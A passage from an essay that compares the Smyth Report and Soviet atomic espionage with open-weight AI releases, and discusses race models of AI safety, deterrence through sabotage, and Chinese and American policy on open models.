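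Smyth could include facts that were already known, fairly obvious or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". The resulting book contained a lot of physics and much less chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were among the hardest parts of the work. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading". Von Hippel's reply, *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, points out that Groves's preface stated the limits openly. Smyth's own preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* also told readers that secrecy had affected the book's content and emphasis.

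Some officials had argued that the report would help the Soviet Union too much, and the Soviets translated it quickly. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of fission interfere with the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. The edition that Princeton University Press published a month later omitted that sentence. The Russian translation mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence, so the deletion may even have drawn attention to the secret. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail.

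The Soviets also kept spying. In November 1945, three months after the report came out, secret police chief Lavrenty Beria wrote to Stalin about an operation against Bohr, who had returned to Copenhagen. He said that Bohr's well-known support for scientific exchange "gave us grounds" to send people to him (*Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, 1945). A Soviet physicist visited Bohr twice with questions that Igor Kurchatov and other atomic scientists had prepared in Moscow. *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945) contains Bohr's answers to 22 of them.

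The Soviets first asked Bohr how the Americans had produced large quantities of uranium 235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, and which method now looked best. Bohr replied that the theory was no secret. Kurchatov (1945), in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, noted that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work, including a categorical one about the American method. The Smyth Report had already outlined which methods worked, so the Soviets seem to have been partly checking what they had read. That was reasonable, because a rival's official history could be a trick. Anyone with the hardware can check published weights by running them, without needing a spy, but can't use them to confirm what a lab claims about how it made them.

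The historian Michael Gordin concludes that the Soviets did well by combining spies with careful study of open sources. According to Shepherd Express' review of his book, *Red Cloud at Dawn*, American publications didn't contain enough to build a bomb but gave a well-organised state a general blueprint. So the Smyth Report probably guided Soviet espionage more than it replaced it. There is no sign that the report made the Soviets more open in return. The Americans put enormous effort into predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, yet the test of August 1949 surprised everyone, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

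The Smyth Report explained the principles behind the atomic bomb but withheld the bomb itself. An open-weight release does nearly the reverse, since it provides a working model that can partly replace a stolen one. But both leave out much of the practical knowledge needed to build the product, which the Soviets still had to find out.

### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Bohr assumed that states would be calmer if they could see what their rivals were doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which the opposite can happen. Teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as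 intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, and both know these figures. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it will cut its safety almost to zero if that lets it win, which would give it a score of nearly 1.0. The stronger team has to match that score, so it can keep a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

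The table shows the chance of disaster in this race, in a more lopsided one, and on average when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Capabilities 1.2 and 1.0 | Capabilities 1.6 and 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 80% | 0% | 42% |

With these values, a team that doesn't know where it stands takes every precaution, because it would gain no more by cutting safety than it would lose through the added risk of disaster. When both teams' capabilities are public, the race is safe if the leader is far ahead and very dangerous if the lead is narrow. On average, making capabilities public increases the danger here, though Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private when the teams are less hostile and capability matters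 less.

The model is unrealistic in assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

*P* = e^(*mk*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.) In an example with great hostility, public information was more dangerous than private only when *m* was above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. When luck mattered more, it was safer for states to know each other's strength, because they often found that they were far apart and stopped competing so hard. One way to arrive at the public case, they note, is for espionage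 to become so good that nobody can keep a secret.

States competed under both secrecy and openness during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but didn't show them. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had four such missiles to their own 40. Ignorance clearly made that race worse, but learning the truth didn't end the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was visible to everyone. It showed Washington that a rival was slightly ahead, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

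### Openness about what?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-author of the race model, later distinguished between the kinds of openness an AI developer could choose. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argues that sharing scientific methods and source code would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the lead. A leader that needed six months to make its system safe might then be unable to pause that long without losing its lead to someone less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study using a related model, gives another reason to worry about a closer race. When rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

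Bostrom sees more mixed effects from openness about capabilities. It helps governments and the public prepare, but it could also intensify the race. He is more favourable to openness about a project's goals and who controls it, because rivals who expect to benefit from the project's success have less reason to cut corners on safety.

Publishing weights combines some of these effects, because it gives other developers a working model to adapt and lets anyone measure what the model can do. But the measurement is soon out of date. American officials can test Kimi K3.1 Pro to learn what Moonshot was able to build by October 2026, but not what it has trained since. Anthropic has warned that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. Rival governments therefore still have most of their reasons to gather intelligence after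 a release.

A release shows that a country can do at least this much, which may alarm its rivals. Webster writes that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that China was less far behind than most people had thought. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, says Kimi K3 had the same effect on many people in Washington and Silicon Valley. In the race model, the most dangerous thing a leader can learn is that a rival is close behind. These releases seem to have caused more alarm than relief, though the comparison with Sputnik is imperfect because American labs were already racing one another as fast as they could.

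The pacification argument is stronger if open release reduces enmity. A country that expects a free copy of whatever its rival builds has less to fear from losing. In the example with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, halving the enmity to 0.5 would double the leader's safety level to 0.4 and cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. But sharing may also shrink the lead, and nobody knows which effect is larger. If sharing halved the lead to 0.1 as well, the safety level would return to 0.2 and the gain would disappear.

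Openness will reduce enmity only if rivals also believe it will continue. Bostrom points out that a developer that can stop being open whenever it likes hasn't made a credible commitment. Webster gives the example of Alibaba, which kept the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model private earlier in 2026, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Meta also stopped publishing its best models and later partly resumed. A government planning for the next decade could hardly rely on either company to keep publishing its best models.

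### Would less spying be a good thing?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that less espionage is an improvement. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would threaten every other state's survival, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, with anything from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. If every state expects this, none should attempt such a project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

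Such threats work only if states know what their rivals are building. The strategy therefore relies on intelligence operations, including cyber-espionage, to detect dangerous projects. In their scheme, Hendrycks and colleagues see a spy's discovery of how far a training run has progressed as something that may help prevent a war. They also recommend more transparency about data centres. But they want better protection for the weights of the most advanced models, because a stolen model that spreads to terrorists and other rogue actors would make everyone less safe.

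A lab can't easily let in the first and keep out the second. The same intruder might do both, and a lab with defences at RAND's level 5 would probably stop both. A rival that could no longer see into the lab might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one in time. Open release could reduce the reason to steal some weights without making labs harder to observe, which would suit this strategy better than a general fall in espionage. Open release might also make a monopoly less likely by keeping rivals closer together.

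This seems to contradict the race model, in which knowing a rival's strength can be harmful. The conclusions differ because teams in the model can respond to that knowledge only by taking more or fewer precautions, whereas a state in *Superintelligence Strategy* can threaten sabotage. It is doubtful that rivals would believe such a threat. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If threats to attack a data centre are equally hard to carry out, better intelligence might only help governments judge how fast they have to race.

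### How Beijing and Washington treat open release

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this to mean that Beijing had committed itself to open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" was already in a Chinese plan from 2017, before today's language models existed, and Xi ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development against security. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but so far has chosen not to.

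Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to restrict open releases after a serious cyberattack using a Chinese model, or proof that a model could help create a new disease, than because open models help dissidents. People often predict restrictions for the latter reason, but he finds this unlikely because the state watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Even after a cyberattack or such proof, Beijing might demand safeguards instead of banning releases. Chinese experts have also told him that American labs, being ahead, will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. If this is partly why Beijing tolerates open releases, China might become less open if its labs took the lead.

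The benefits Webster lists for China are mostly competitive, and reassuring the United States isn't among them. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and cloud customers, improve China's image abroad, and undercut the expensive American models while Washington is restricting chip sales.

Washington doesn't appear reassured. Chan reports worries that China could gain an advantage in hacking if the American lead disappears, and that cheap Chinese models are drawing customers away from companies that have spent heavily on data centres. In July 2026, some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic opposed a ban, although it competes with those models. A ban would not stop the Chinese government from building powerful AI, and criminals would ignore it. The company wants tighter chip controls, action against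 distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It thinks China might accept limited cooperation because both countries have an interest in preventing biological attacks.

There are only slight signs that one country's openness has made the other less secretive. Chinese competition was probably one reason OpenAI and Meta have published model weights since DeepSeek released R1, but both companies kept their strongest models private. American secrecy doesn't seem to have made Chinese labs more secretive either. Webster attributes Alibaba's brief change of policy mainly to commercial motives, because a company with a large cloud service can earn more by running its best model for customers than a startup can.

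Releasing one model openly doesn't seem to make even the same company less secretive about its next one, judging by the reported travel restrictions on DeepSeek's engineers.
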